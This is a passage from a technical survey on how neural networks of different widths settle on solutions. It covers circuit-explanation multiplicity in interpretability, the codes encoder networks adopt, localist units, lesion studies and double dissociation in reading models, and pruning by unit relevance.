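Smieja's explanation was that training favours solutions that capture the regularities in the data. Gradient descent adds up the weight changes that would reduce the error on each pattern. When the patterns follow a common rule, a change that reduces the error on one often reduces it on others, so the network moves quickly towards weights that work for all of them. Weights that store each pattern separately may also give a low training error, but the changes that lead to them don't reinforce one another in this way. Smieja suggested that the regular solutions either occur more often among the possible weights or can be reached by training from a wider range of starting points.

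This account is plausible, but his experiments didn't test it directly. He counted solutions on parity, not on the diagnosis task, where generalization stayed high. Parity also lacks the kind of regularity his explanation relies on. Changing any single input reverses the correct answer, so the patterns most similar to a missing one all have the opposite target. Even on the diagnosis task, similar values of G show only that the networks were about equally accurate on new cases, and they could have reached that accuracy with quite different hidden layers.

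### Solutions that exist and solutions that training reaches

Smieja's argument depends on a distinction between the solutions available to a network, which are those that some setting of the weights would produce, and the solutions that training reaches. Training may reach only a few of the available solutions, or reach some far more often than others. Suppose a network has 1,000 available solutions but 99% of training runs end in the same one. The architecture alone would then be a poor guide to what the network will learn, but anyone who had inspected one trained network could predict the next quite well.

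Measuring the solutions available to a network requires a different experiment from measuring the ones that training reaches. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) explored the space of all possible weights to find how likely each input-output mapping is. This involves no training, so the result describes the architecture. Smieja instead ran back-propagation from different starting weights and examined where it ended, so although he wrote about available solutions, he counted the ones that training reached.

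Even for exclusive-or, training can fail to find a solution that exists. The blog post *investigating basin volume with xor networks* describes a small network with logistic units that could in theory compute exclusive-or but consistently got only 75% of the training patterns right, even with tuned training settings. Adding a third hidden unit made training much easier, although a solution was possible without it.

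### Many explanations of a single network

Different networks can solve the same task, and more than one explanation may fit a single network, even when all its weights are known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a paper on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. They trained networks on logic functions such as exclusive-or, and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation.

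They tested two strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces its behaviour without the rest, and then interprets the circuit by assigning a logical operation to each unit. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network where the algorithm's intermediate results might be stored.

For one network trained on exclusive-or, the first strategy produced 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy produced 159 valid ways of matching an algorithm to parts of the network.

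A hand-made example shows how a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose one hidden unit is on when at least one input is on, and another is on unless both inputs are. For the input 00, the two units are in states 0 and 1; for 01 and 10, they are in states 1 and 1; and for 11, they are in states 1 and 0. The output should be on only for 01 and 10. An analyst could say that the output unit checks whether both hidden units are on, or that it checks whether they are in the same state. These rules differ only when both hidden units are off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs.

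An interchange intervention can distinguish between them. The analyst runs the network on one input but replaces the activation of a chosen unit with the value it has on another input. Here, running the network on 11 while giving the first hidden unit its value from 00 would leave both hidden units off. The output would then be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The second strategy uses interventions like this to test whether the network and the proposed algorithm respond to changes in the same way. This is a more demanding test than comparing outputs, but Méloux and colleagues still found many matches that passed it.

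### The effect of width on the number of explanations

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000 by one count, and from 8 to about 3,700 by another. A follow-up study of small networks trained on logic functions, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also reported significantly more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit, and task complexity was a much better predictor. On simpler tasks, networks tended to have one causal pathway but increasing numbers of redundant circuits.

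Some growth of this kind is inevitable. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k units and one output has k² + 3k connections. Keeping or removing each connection gives about 1,000 candidate circuits when k is 2, and about a trillion when k is 5. Even if only a tiny fraction of them work, the larger network can have far more valid circuits.

Many of the alternatives may also be trivial variations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives two general ways to turn one description into another. The analyst can express an intermediate result in different coordinates and adjust the next step to match, or add a variable that has no effect on the output. Requiring the smallest possible circuit would rule out the second change, but finding that circuit is computationally intractable in general. A count of 910,000 explanations therefore means that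 the usual criteria are too weak to select one, not that a network contains 910,000 different algorithms.

### Responses to the result

Méloux and colleagues argued that the problem persists in larger networks, and that researchers must either adopt stricter criteria or stop expecting a unique explanation. The blog post *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined* (2025) favours the second option. Its author rebuilt the exclusive-or example with a hand-defined network instead of a trained one, and concluded that several explanations can be valid at once, each describing the computation at a different level of abstraction. On this view, 'the output checks for a mismatch' and a list of what each hidden unit does could both be correct.

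The first option has had partial success. *comparing across possible worlds*, part of a series of blog posts about small networks that compute logic functions, treats a circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. Several circuits passed two basic tests. The behaviour remained when everything except the circuit received activations from a different input, and disappeared when only the circuit did. Two further scores, for how far the surroundings can produce or disrupt the behaviour, singled out one set of hidden units. But those units could reproduce the behaviour with several different subsets of their connections, all with the same scores, so in this example stricter criteria identified the units but not the connections.

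Other researchers have looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes circuits for the same task that have very little in common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), however, reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons, in which alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low but less common when it was high.

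It is less clear whether the alternatives do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations needn't be unique, but reports that varying reasonable choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The choice between two circuits may matter little if they can replace each other, but if they can't, the analyst's choice of method affects what the explanation predicts.

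All this makes two trained networks harder to compare. Two analysts could report different circuits for identical copies of one network, so reports of different circuits in two networks don't show that their solutions differ. A fairer comparison applies the same exhaustive test to both. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) does this, using interchange interventions to test each set of components and find the smallest one that carries a particular piece of information.

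The test was applied to 30 recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. All 30 performed their task with 100% accuracy. With a required success rate of 90%, the smallest set had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The size of the smallest set is a property of the network, so these differences don't depend on which of several valid circuits an analyst picks. The size does depend on the required success rate and on when training stops. In one language model, with the rate set at 95%, the smallest set grew from two components to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training.

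## Encoder tasks: which code the hidden layer adopts as it grows

In parity, patterns with the same target can produce the same hidden activations. In an encoder task, every pattern has its own target, so each needs different hidden activations. Exactly one of N input units is on, and the network must turn on the matching one of N output units, with all the information passing through a hidden layer of fewer than N units. A network with four inputs, two hidden units and four outputs is called a 4-2-4 encoder. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, used the task to test whether training could produce a code that nobody had specified.

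### Two codes for four items

Since only one input is on, the activation of hidden unit j for item i is σ(wⱼᵢ + bⱼ). With logistic units and zero biases, a weight of 5 gives an activation of 0.993, a weight of −5 gives 0.007 and a weight of 0 gives 0.5. Each item has its own weight into each hidden unit, so training can place an item anywhere in the space of hidden activations without moving the others. The only restriction is that each output unit has to separate its own item from the rest.

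Here are two codes that allow this, one binary and one with intermediate activations:

| Item | Binary code | Intermediate code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |

In the binary code, the output unit for C can have weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −15. Its total input is then 5 for C, −5 for B and D, and −15 for A, so the output is 0.993 for C and below 0.01 for the others. In the intermediate code, weights of 0 and 20 with the same bias give the same totals.

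The four points form a square in both codes. The intermediate square is the binary one rotated by 45 degrees and shrunk by about 30%, so the representational geometry is the same apart from its scale. But each unit in the binary code splits the items into two pairs, while the second unit in the intermediate code is most active for C alone and least active for A alone.

### Two hidden units are enough for any N

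A binary code needs log₂ N hidden units, but *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem* (Kruglyak, 1990) constructs networks that solve the task with two for any N. If the items' hidden activations lie on a circle, a straight line can separate each item from all the others.

Phatak et al. (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, also proved that two hidden units are necessary when N is above 2. With a single hidden unit, the items lie along a line, and an output that only rises or only falls along that line can't be on for a middle item alone. But Liang et al. (1995), in *How to Solve the N-Bit Encoder Problem with One Hidden Unit*, gave a construction with one, so the minimum depends on the conditions. The difference could come from how the outputs are read. Suppose three items have hidden activations h of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the total inputs to their outputs are 0, h −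 0.25 and 2h − 1. Each item's own output is then the largest, even though no fixed threshold would turn on the middle item's output for that item alone.

Solutions with two hidden units become harder to use as N grows, because neighbouring items on the circle move closer together. On a circle of diameter 1, keeping the gap of 10 between the total inputs in the example above requires an outgoing weight of 20 for four items, 68 for eight and 263 for sixteen. Neighbouring corners of a binary code stay one unit apart, so weights of 10 per hidden unit are enough for any N.

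### How often training reached binary codes

In a paper at the 1991 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Chan, a computer scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, examined the codes that training produces. Chan stopped training when the total error fell below 0.1%, and repeated it with different starting weights, learning rates and momentum settings, and with other training algorithms.

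Every repeat of the 4-2-4 task gave a more or less binary code. Binary codes were also the most common result in 8-3-8 networks, but in some runs items had moved from the corners of the cube of hidden-unit activations to its edges. For example, four items could stay at the corners of one face while the other four sat halfway along the edges of the opposite face, and a plane could still separate each item from the rest. Almost none of the 16-4-16 networks had a binary code. Chan described these frequencies in words and gave no counts.

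Chan suggested that more hidden units gave the items more freedom in where to go. The low error partly supports this, because training didn't have to produce a binary code once another arrangement worked. In all three networks, a binary code must put exactly one item at each corner, which also becomes less likely to happen by chance as the network grows. If each item started nearest to a randomly chosen corner, no two items would share a corner in about one run in 11 for 4-2-4, one in 416 for 8-3-8 and one in 880,000 for 16-4-16. These figures don't predict how often training produces a binary code, because training moves the items (4-2-4 networks reached binary codes every time), but they show how much more rearranging the larger task requires.

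The task grew from four items to sixteen as the hidden layer grew. The critical number stayed at two, so the spare hidden units also increased, from none to two. The decline in binary codes therefore can't be attributed to spare units alone.

Chan's other experiments include a fairer comparison, in which the number of items stays at eight. In 8-2-8 networks, the items lay roughly on a circle, which requires intermediate activations. In 8-3-8 networks, they mostly lay at the corners. Adding a hidden unit without changing the task thus made binary codes more common, whereas they became less common in the series where the numbers of items and hidden units both grew.

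The neighbouring layers also affected the code. When Chan placed a two-unit layer between two four-unit layers, making an 8-4-2-4-8 network, the eight items spread over the whole space instead of forming a circle. The output units no longer received input directly from the two-unit layer, so a single straight line didn't have to separate each item from the others there.

### When the patterns overlap

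Chan also trained 4-2-4 networks on sets drawn from the six patterns that have two of the four units on, such as 1100. Any four of these patterns gave the same arrangement as the ordinary task. With five, one pattern moved to the centre, and with six, training failed.

Geometry can explain both changes. Each output unit divides the space of hidden activations with a straight line. Opposite patterns, such as 1100 and 0011, lie on different sides of all four lines, so each must be in an unbounded outer region. Four lines create at most eight outer regions, and moving from one to the next switches a single output, so at most four of them can have exactly two outputs on. Any five patterns include two opposite pairs, which take up those four regions and leave only an enclosed region for the fifth. Six patterns include three opposite pairs, which would need six of these outer regions, so that network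 could not have succeeded with any starting weights or training procedure.

### One spare unit on an unchanged task

Ackley and his co-authors had already directly tested a spare hidden unit in 1985, using a Boltzmann machine trained without back-propagation. The units in a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their total input. The 4-2-4 network found a binary code in all 250 tests. They then added a third hidden unit without changing the task.

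The 4-3-4 network quickly found four different codes, and over 200 trials it always went on to change them until every pair differed in at least two units. One such set is 000, 011, 101 and 110. Cybertronai's *4-3-4 over-complete encoder*, an undated reproduction of the experiment, notes that only two of the 70 ways to choose four codes from the eight available have this property. In these solutions each unit is on for two of the four items, and the network could lose any one unit and still tell all four items apart.

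The reproduction reached such a code with 18 of 30 seeds. In the other 12 runs, at least two items shared a code. But its program restarted training whenever the codes stayed too close together for too long, so the success rate is weak evidence of what training would do without restarts. The original result may also depend on the Boltzmann machine's random switching, which makes it risky for two codes to differ in only one unit. Ordinary back-propagation networks have no such noise, and their hidden units can settle at intermediate values.

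### Counting local codes in wider layers

Encoder networks have narrow hidden layers by design, so they can't show whether a wide layer would develop units dedicated to single categories. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) looked for such units in layers of different sizes, including 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units.

Their standard task had 500 input patterns of 500 bits each, divided equally among ten categories. Every pattern in a category shared a block of 50 ones, and a third of its remaining 450 bits, chosen at random, were also ones. The target for each category was a pattern of 50 bits, half of them ones. All the networks learned the task perfectly, and each point on the researchers' curves was an average over at least ten networks.

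A hidden unit counted as a local code if its activations for one category were all above or all below its activations for every other category, by more than 0.05. For example, a unit with activations of 0.62 to 0.71 for one category and 0.10 to 0.50 for the rest qualifies, because the gap between the two ranges is 0.12.

This criterion is easy to apply, but its result depends on how the code lines up with the units. Neither unit in the binary 4-2-4 code meets it for any item, while each unit in the intermediate code meets it for two, even though the two networks give identical outputs. Like Smieja's similarity score, the criterion also does not account for outgoing weights.

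Between 0% and 10% of the hidden units were usually local codes. Their number was highest with 1,000 hidden units, and their share of the layer was highest with 500. The number must change little between these sizes, because curves that Gale and colleagues fitted in a related experiment give about 20 local codes at both, or 4% of the smaller layer and 2% of the larger. They suggested that local codes use limited capacity efficiently, and that very wide layers have enough capacity to make local codes unnecessary.

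The height and position of the peak also depended on the data. Fewer examples per category produced more local codes, and doubling the training set to 1,000 patterns moved the peak to a smaller layer. When only a ninth of the random bits were ones, there were many more local codes and the peak moved to 2,000 hidden units. Removing ones at random from each category's shared block had the opposite effect, and local codes disappeared when about 40% of the block was missing.

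Changing the hidden units from logistic to rectified linear produced slightly more local codes, and their number peaked at a smaller hidden-layer width. Gale and colleagues thought this might be because rectified linear units train faster and all training runs were the same length. But they reported that the number of local codes stopped changing once a network reached perfect accuracy, which makes that explanation less convincing. Giving each category its own output unit, as in an encoder task, removed nearly all the local codes.

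They also tested dropout, which disables a random share of hidden units during training:

| Units disabled | Networks trained | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8 to 34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4 to 29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7 to 41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15 to 57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0 to 125 |

Gale and colleagues concluded that dropout increases the number of local codes, but the increase is clear only at dropout rates of 70% and above. They reasoned that losing a few units always damages a fully distributed code, but damages a local code only if its own unit is lost. Duplicate local codes for the same category give further protection, and 74 local codes for ten categories must include many duplicates. Even without dropout, networks that differed only in their random choices had between 8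 and 34 local codes.

### More recent work on width and selectivity

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* reported in 2022 that small models with more neurons per layer were more monosemantic, meaning that more of their units each responded to only one input feature. Extra width doesn't guarantee this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the hidden layer had room to give every feature its own direction, but random starting weights led several features to share a unit. Sparsity penalties or noise could then preserve the overlap.

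The number of selective units can also rise while their share falls, as it did between 500 and 1,000 units in the 2018 survey. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar pattern in the number of units that take part in a computation, though it didn't measure whether they were selective. Its networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. As the first hidden layer grew from 32 to 2,048 units, the effective number taking part rose from 30 to 332, but their share of the layer fell from 94% to 16%. A modified learning rule kept the share at 98% or above at every width, so the share fell because of the usual training rule, not because greater width required it.

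The activation function can matter just as much at a fixed width. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the output. They called a unit specialised if its incoming weights aligned with the directions relevant to one cluster. With the rectified linear activation, about 3,900 units were active and 16% of those were specialised. With GELU, a smooth alternative, only about 430 were active but 78% of those were specialised. The GELU network therefore had a higher share of specialised units but fewer in total, roughly 335 compared with 610.

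Even in very small networks, training can produce hidden units that a designer would not expect. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two hand-built classifiers with two inputs. One has four first-layer units that each handle a single input, and the other has three that mix the inputs. Networks trained with the same layer sizes matched neither design. The one with four units had two single-input units and two that mixed the inputs, while the one with three had two that depended mainly on one input and one that mixed both. The paper also notes that rotating the input features by 45 degrees would swap the descriptions of the hand-built networks, much as a 45-degree turn changes which units are selective in the 4-2-4 code.

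### What the layer sizes could have predicted

For the smallest encoders, the layer sizes and the task together allow quite precise predictions. With two hidden units connected directly to the outputs, every item must be at an outer corner of the arrangement, so it is unsurprising that the items form a rough circle. The sizes don't determine whether four items will be at the corners of the square or halfway along its sides, but the corners need smaller outgoing weights, which is a reason to expect the binary code that Chan found. Predicting a binary code would usually be right for 8-3-8 networks and almost always wrong for 16-4-16 networks.

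The 2018 survey supports the prediction that most units in wide layers won't be local codes, but the number of local codes depends heavily on the data, the output code and the amount of dropout. For the standard network without dropout, a reasonable forecast would be 9 to 28 local codes, which is two standard deviations either side of the mean for 220 trained networks. Nobody could have calculated that range from the layer sizes.

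## Damaging small and large networks that learned rules and exceptions

Neuropsychologists learn about the normal mind partly from what people can no longer do after brain damage, and pay particular attention to pairs of patients with opposite impairments. Bullinaria's 2005 book chapter *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, while patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

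This pattern is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one ability but spares a second, and another lesion does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have traditionally inferred that the two abilities depend on separate modules, meaning that each needs some part of the brain that the other doesn't. For reading, some researchers concluded that one module looks up whole words and another applies spelling rules.

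Experimenters can test this inference on a trained network, because they know how it is built and can damage it as often as necessary. If a network with a single, undivided hidden layer shows a double dissociation, the pattern doesn't require separate modules. These experiments also matter for comparing trained networks. Removing a hidden unit and seeing what fails can show what the unit does, but the result applies to other networks only if it doesn't depend on the hidden layer's width or the random seed.

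### Opposite deficits in a network with 16 hidden units

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained small networks on a rule and a set of exceptions to it. One typical network had eight binary inputs, 16 hidden units (about twice the critical number) and eight outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible inputs, the correct output was a copy of the input. The other 32 inputs began with four ones or four zeros, and for these the network had to flip the last three bits, so that 11110101 became 11110010. Each exception appeared twice as often in training as each regular pattern.

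The researchers then damaged the trained network in several ways and counted the errors. These were the strongest effects they found:

| Damage | Regular patterns wrong | Exceptions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden unit 1 | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing hidden unit 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input-to-hidden connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different input-to-hidden connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
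| Shrinking all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Rescaling each weight at random | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |

Removing each of the two connections separately produced a clear double dissociation. The network got half the exceptions and only one regular pattern wrong without the first connection, but 93 regular patterns and no exceptions wrong without the second. A network that grew its hidden layer through a variant of cascade-correlation produced similar results, so the effect wasn't limited to one training procedure.

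Bullinaria and Chater rejected interpretations such as the idea that the second connection carries the rule, because the crucial units and connections had large effects on the outputs but no identifiable function of their own. Some of the errors on exceptions even affected bits that the network only had to copy.

The evidence for hidden unit 2 is also weaker than its test result suggests. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed errors with those expected by chance, gave a probability below 0.008 for the unit's effect. But the researchers also ran the test 10,000 times on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It gave a probability of 0.01 or less 806 times, when about 100 such results were expected, and a probability of one in 10,000 or less 85 times, when one was expected. This is probably because the test treats errors on different patterns as independent, although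 patterns that share input bits also share weights. On another task, based on parity, extreme results were much rarer than the test predicted.

### Why the effect disappears in larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater followed this up in 1995 with *Connectionist Modelling: Implications for Cognitive Neuropsychology*. They removed random hidden units or connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them. According to Bullinaria, damage to small networks made performance on individual items fluctuate wildly, and either the regular items or the exceptions could suffer more, producing double dissociations. As the networks grew, these were replaced by single dissociations in which the exceptions were always lost first. All four kinds of damage had very similar effects.

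His explanation is that each of Sanger's contributions matters less as a network widens. Bullinaria later sampled 10,000 contributions from networks with 30 and 100 hidden units that had learned a similar mixture of regular and irregular items. With 30 units, many contributions were much larger than the total they belonged to, because others cancelled them, but very few were larger than the total with 100 units.

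A simplified example shows how the number of contributors changes the effect of damage. Suppose a regular item and an exception each start with a total input of 4 to their output unit, and each needs at least 2.2 to count as correct. In a network with three hidden units, unit 1 contributes 2 to the regular item only, unit 2 contributes 2 to both items, and unit 3 contributes 2 to the exception only. A larger network has 100 units in place of each of these, and each unit contributes 0.02. Removing a third of the units then has these effects:

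| Network | Units removed | Total for the regular item | Total for the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden units | Unit 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 hidden units | Unit 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 hidden units | Unit 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 hidden units | 100 at random | About 2.67 | About 2.67 |

The average total after damage is 2.67 for both items in both networks. But in the small network, removing unit 1 destroys only the regular item and removing unit 3 destroys only the exception. In the large network, both items survive because each loses about 67 of its 200 contributors, give or take four, and would fail only if it lost more than 90.

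The large network still contains units that serve only one item. Removing exactly the 100 units that serve only the regular item would reduce that item's total to 2 and leave the exception's at 4. Random damage is extremely unlikely to remove exactly those units, so averaging removes the double dissociation even though the units still differ.

### Why exceptions are lost first

The two items in the example start with equal totals, but training usually leaves regular items with larger totals, because similar items that follow the same rule require similar weight changes. Bullinaria showed this with a partly trained reading network. Further training on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", while training on "pint" increased it, because "pint" requires a different sound for the same letters. Training on "comb", which had as high an error as "pint", had little effect on the error for "tint".

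Suppose a regular item has a total of 5 and an exception has a total of 3. In a large network, removing a given fraction of the units reduces both totals by about the same fraction. The exception falls below 2.2 when about 27% of the units are gone, and the regular item does so at about 56%. Between these levels, the network has lost the exception but kept the regular item, and no level of damage makes it lose the regular item but keep the exception.

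Shrinking all the outgoing weights by the same factor reduces the totals in the same way, without the random fluctuations. Bullinaria therefore recommended shrinking a small network's weights to approximate how a larger network would respond to losing units. In the network with 16 hidden units, shrinking the weights destroyed almost all the exceptions and none of the regular patterns, even though removing single connections had sometimes hurt the exceptions more and sometimes the regular patterns more.

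### A reading network with 300 hidden units

Bullinaria's reading-aloud network is a more realistic test, because English spelling has many partial rules and exceptions. He gave it a wide hidden layer so that losing any one unit would have little effect. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, the network pronounced all of them correctly, along with 98.8% of 166 new, invented words.

KT's difficulty with irregular words is called surface dyslexia, and WB's difficulty with invented words is called phonological dyslexia. A single network would have to show both after damage to account for the double dissociation. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, tried six kinds of damage, increasing each until the network got nothing right. Five produced errors like those in surface dyslexia: shrinking the weights proportionally, reducing them by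 constant amounts, adding noise, removing connections and removing hidden units. The sixth, capping the size of the weights, affected regular and irregular words alike, and none of the six produced phonological dyslexia.

As the weights shrink, all the hidden activations move towards 0.5, and the total inputs to the output units fall roughly in parallel. The network chooses the sound with the highest total, so its answer changes first for words where the correct sound had only a small lead. These are mostly uncommon exceptions, and the closest competitor is usually the regular sound. The damaged network therefore tends to make mistakes such as pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "tint", which are also typical of surface dyslexia.

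This supports the claim that a large network loses exceptions first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the damage results come from the network with 300 units. The network also doesn't represent what words mean. Some people with phonological dyslexia may read familiar words through their meanings. If so, the network would lack a necessary component at any width. Bullinaria concluded that the theory of two reading routes had survived the test.

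### Plaut's double dissociation without modules

David Plaut reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He studied the difference between concrete words, such as "chair", and abstract ones, such as "truth". One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete words. Another, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

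Plaut used a network that he had developed with Tim Shallice. It converts letters into a pattern of meaning features and that pattern into sounds. The meaning units also exchange activity with a set of "clean-up" units, which pull an inaccurate pattern towards the meaning of a known word. The network learned 40 words, and each hidden or clean-up layer had only ten units. Plaut and Shallice gave the abstract words fewer meaning features than the concrete ones.

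Removing connections between the letter units and the hidden units mainly impaired the network's performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. The network therefore showed a double dissociation, although Plaut argued that it had no separable components for the two kinds of word.

Bullinaria accepted the result but disputed that it was a contradiction. Concrete words have more features, so they benefit more from the clean-up units, while abstract words depend more on the direct path from letters to meaning. Because these two parts of the network have different roles, damaging one or the other can produce opposite deficits. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether to call the parts modules, and he suggested that researchers avoid the word.

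The reply is convincing, though limited. Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion concerned damage spread at random through a single hidden layer, whereas Plaut damaged two places that the designers had connected differently. Widening each layer should reduce the variation between individual lesions in the same place, but it wouldn't remove the difference between the two places. Plaut's result therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of small size alone.

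Both lesion sites help to process both abstract and concrete words, so the traditional inference from the deficits alone, that the network has a separate store for each kind of word, would be wrong. Plaut also raised a concern about studies of single patients, because lesions of equal size in his network had different effects. One patient's lesion may therefore not show what the damaged site usually contributes, whereas an average over many lesions can.

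### When exceptions are more common than regular items

Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater more directly. It had 45 hidden units, and damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. But Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and Bullinaria attributed the reversal to this difference in frequency. Frequent items get more weight changes, so they can end up with large totals even if they don't follow a rule.

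In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria tested the explanation by training a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, presenting half of each kind 20 times as often as the other half. Among items presented equally often, the regular ones survived more damage. But the network learned the frequent irregular items before the rare regular ones. The frequent irregular items also withstood damage better at first, but the rare regular items did better when the damage was more severe.

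One patient with mild damage to such a system and another with severe damage would therefore show opposite deficits, even though the same undivided layer was damaged in both. Neuropsychologists already knew that different amounts of damage to a shared resource could produce this pattern, and they don't accept it as evidence of modules. But Bullinaria wrote in a 2005 chapter that a large network without modules can show a valid, strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. The claim that large networks show only single dissociations therefore holds only when frequency and other influences on learning are equal.

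*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) also described apparent double dissociations in a single-route, single-mechanism network. Chater later argued, more cautiously than the 1995 result might suggest, that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its own evidence.

### Inferring structure from damage

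A small network can show a double dissociation just because it is small, so the result isn't good evidence of how that network divides its work, and it is even weaker evidence of how a larger network or a brain does. An experimenter can check whether size is the cause by training wider networks on the same data and repeating the damage with several seeds. If the opposite deficits disappear as each unit contributes less, the original units were crucial only because there were so few of them. Engineers who remove hidden units to simplify a network face a related problem, because each removal makes the remaining units more important.

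Retraining a damaged network can also give misleading results. Bullinaria and Chater found that in networks with close to the critical number of hidden units, further training after damage could create, destroy or reverse a dissociation. Networks with plenty of spare hidden units recovered completely, and the dissociations disappeared.

The effects of damage are easier to predict in large networks than in small ones, but the predictions come from the training data rather than from inspecting the hidden units. If two large networks learn the same mixture of regular and irregular items, both should lose the uncommon exceptions first, even if their hidden units have quite different roles. Similar errors after random damage are therefore weak evidence that the two networks learned the same solution.

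The absence of a double dissociation also does not show that a large network has no modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagined a network for arithmetic with 100 units used only for long multiplication, 100 used only for long division and 200 used for everything else. If an experimenter removed 40 of the 400 units at random, the chance that all the division units survived would be about one in 200,000. Almost every lesion of that size would damage both modules. Finding the modules would require removing chosen groups of units, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

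## Training with spare hidden units and then removing them

Experimenters can also remove hidden units during training to turn a large network into a small one. This directly tests how much the training procedure matters. Suppose one network starts with eight hidden units and loses four, while another has four from the start. Both end with the same architecture, so if they consistently reach different solutions, the final number of hidden units can't be the reason.

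### The relevance of a hidden unit

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a conference paper from 1988, described a way to choose which units to remove. They defined the relevance of unit i as the rise in the network's error when the unit is missing:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i).

Measuring this directly takes a separate pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a coefficient αᵢ that multiplies the unit's activation on its way to the next layer. The unit works normally when αᵢ is 1 and has no effect when αᵢ is 0. The slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 then gives an estimate of relevance,

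ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ,

and back-propagation can compute this slope for all units at once.

The estimate assumes that the error keeps changing at the same rate until αᵢ reaches 0. With the squared error, this assumption fails badly once a network has nearly learned its task. Suppose a logistic output has a target of 1 and a total input of 3, made up of 4 from one hidden unit and −1 from everything else. Removing the unit raises the squared error E by 0.266, but the estimated rise is only 0.0086. If the error is the absolute difference between target and output, the true rise is 0.684 and the estimate is 0.181, which is proportionally much closer.

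Mozer and Smolensky trained on the squared error but measured relevance with the absolute error. The choice of measure mattered in a task with four binary inputs, where the output should be on if the first two inputs are on (the rule) or if all four are off (the exception). Networks with two hidden units used one for the rule and one for the exception. With the absolute error, the average relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit as more relevant.

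For logistic outputs with targets of 0 and 1, the estimate based on the absolute error equals the sum, over all outputs and patterns, of the unit's contribution, as Sanger defines it, multiplied by o(1 − o), where o is the output. Outputs near 0.5 therefore get the most weight. Relevance reduces Sanger's array to one number per unit, which is enough to rank the units but not to describe what any of them does.

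### Trimmed networks and networks trained small

The experimenter trains the network until every output is close enough to its target, removes the least relevant hidden unit, and trains again, repeating this until a number of units chosen in advance has been removed. Removing units one at a time is sensible because two units that do the same job can each have low relevance even though the network needs one of them.

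Two of the experiments compared trimmed networks with networks that had the final number of hidden units from the start. In the multiplexor task, two control inputs selected one of four data inputs, and the network had to copy that input to its output. In the random mapping task, the network had to store 20 arbitrary pairs of input and output patterns. A run failed if the network didn't reach the required accuracy within 1,000 passes through the training set.

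| Task | Trained small | Failed runs | Trimmed | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexor | 4 hidden units | 17% | 8 hidden units cut to 4 | 0% |
| Random mapping | 2 hidden units | 17% | 6 hidden units cut to 2 | 8.3% |

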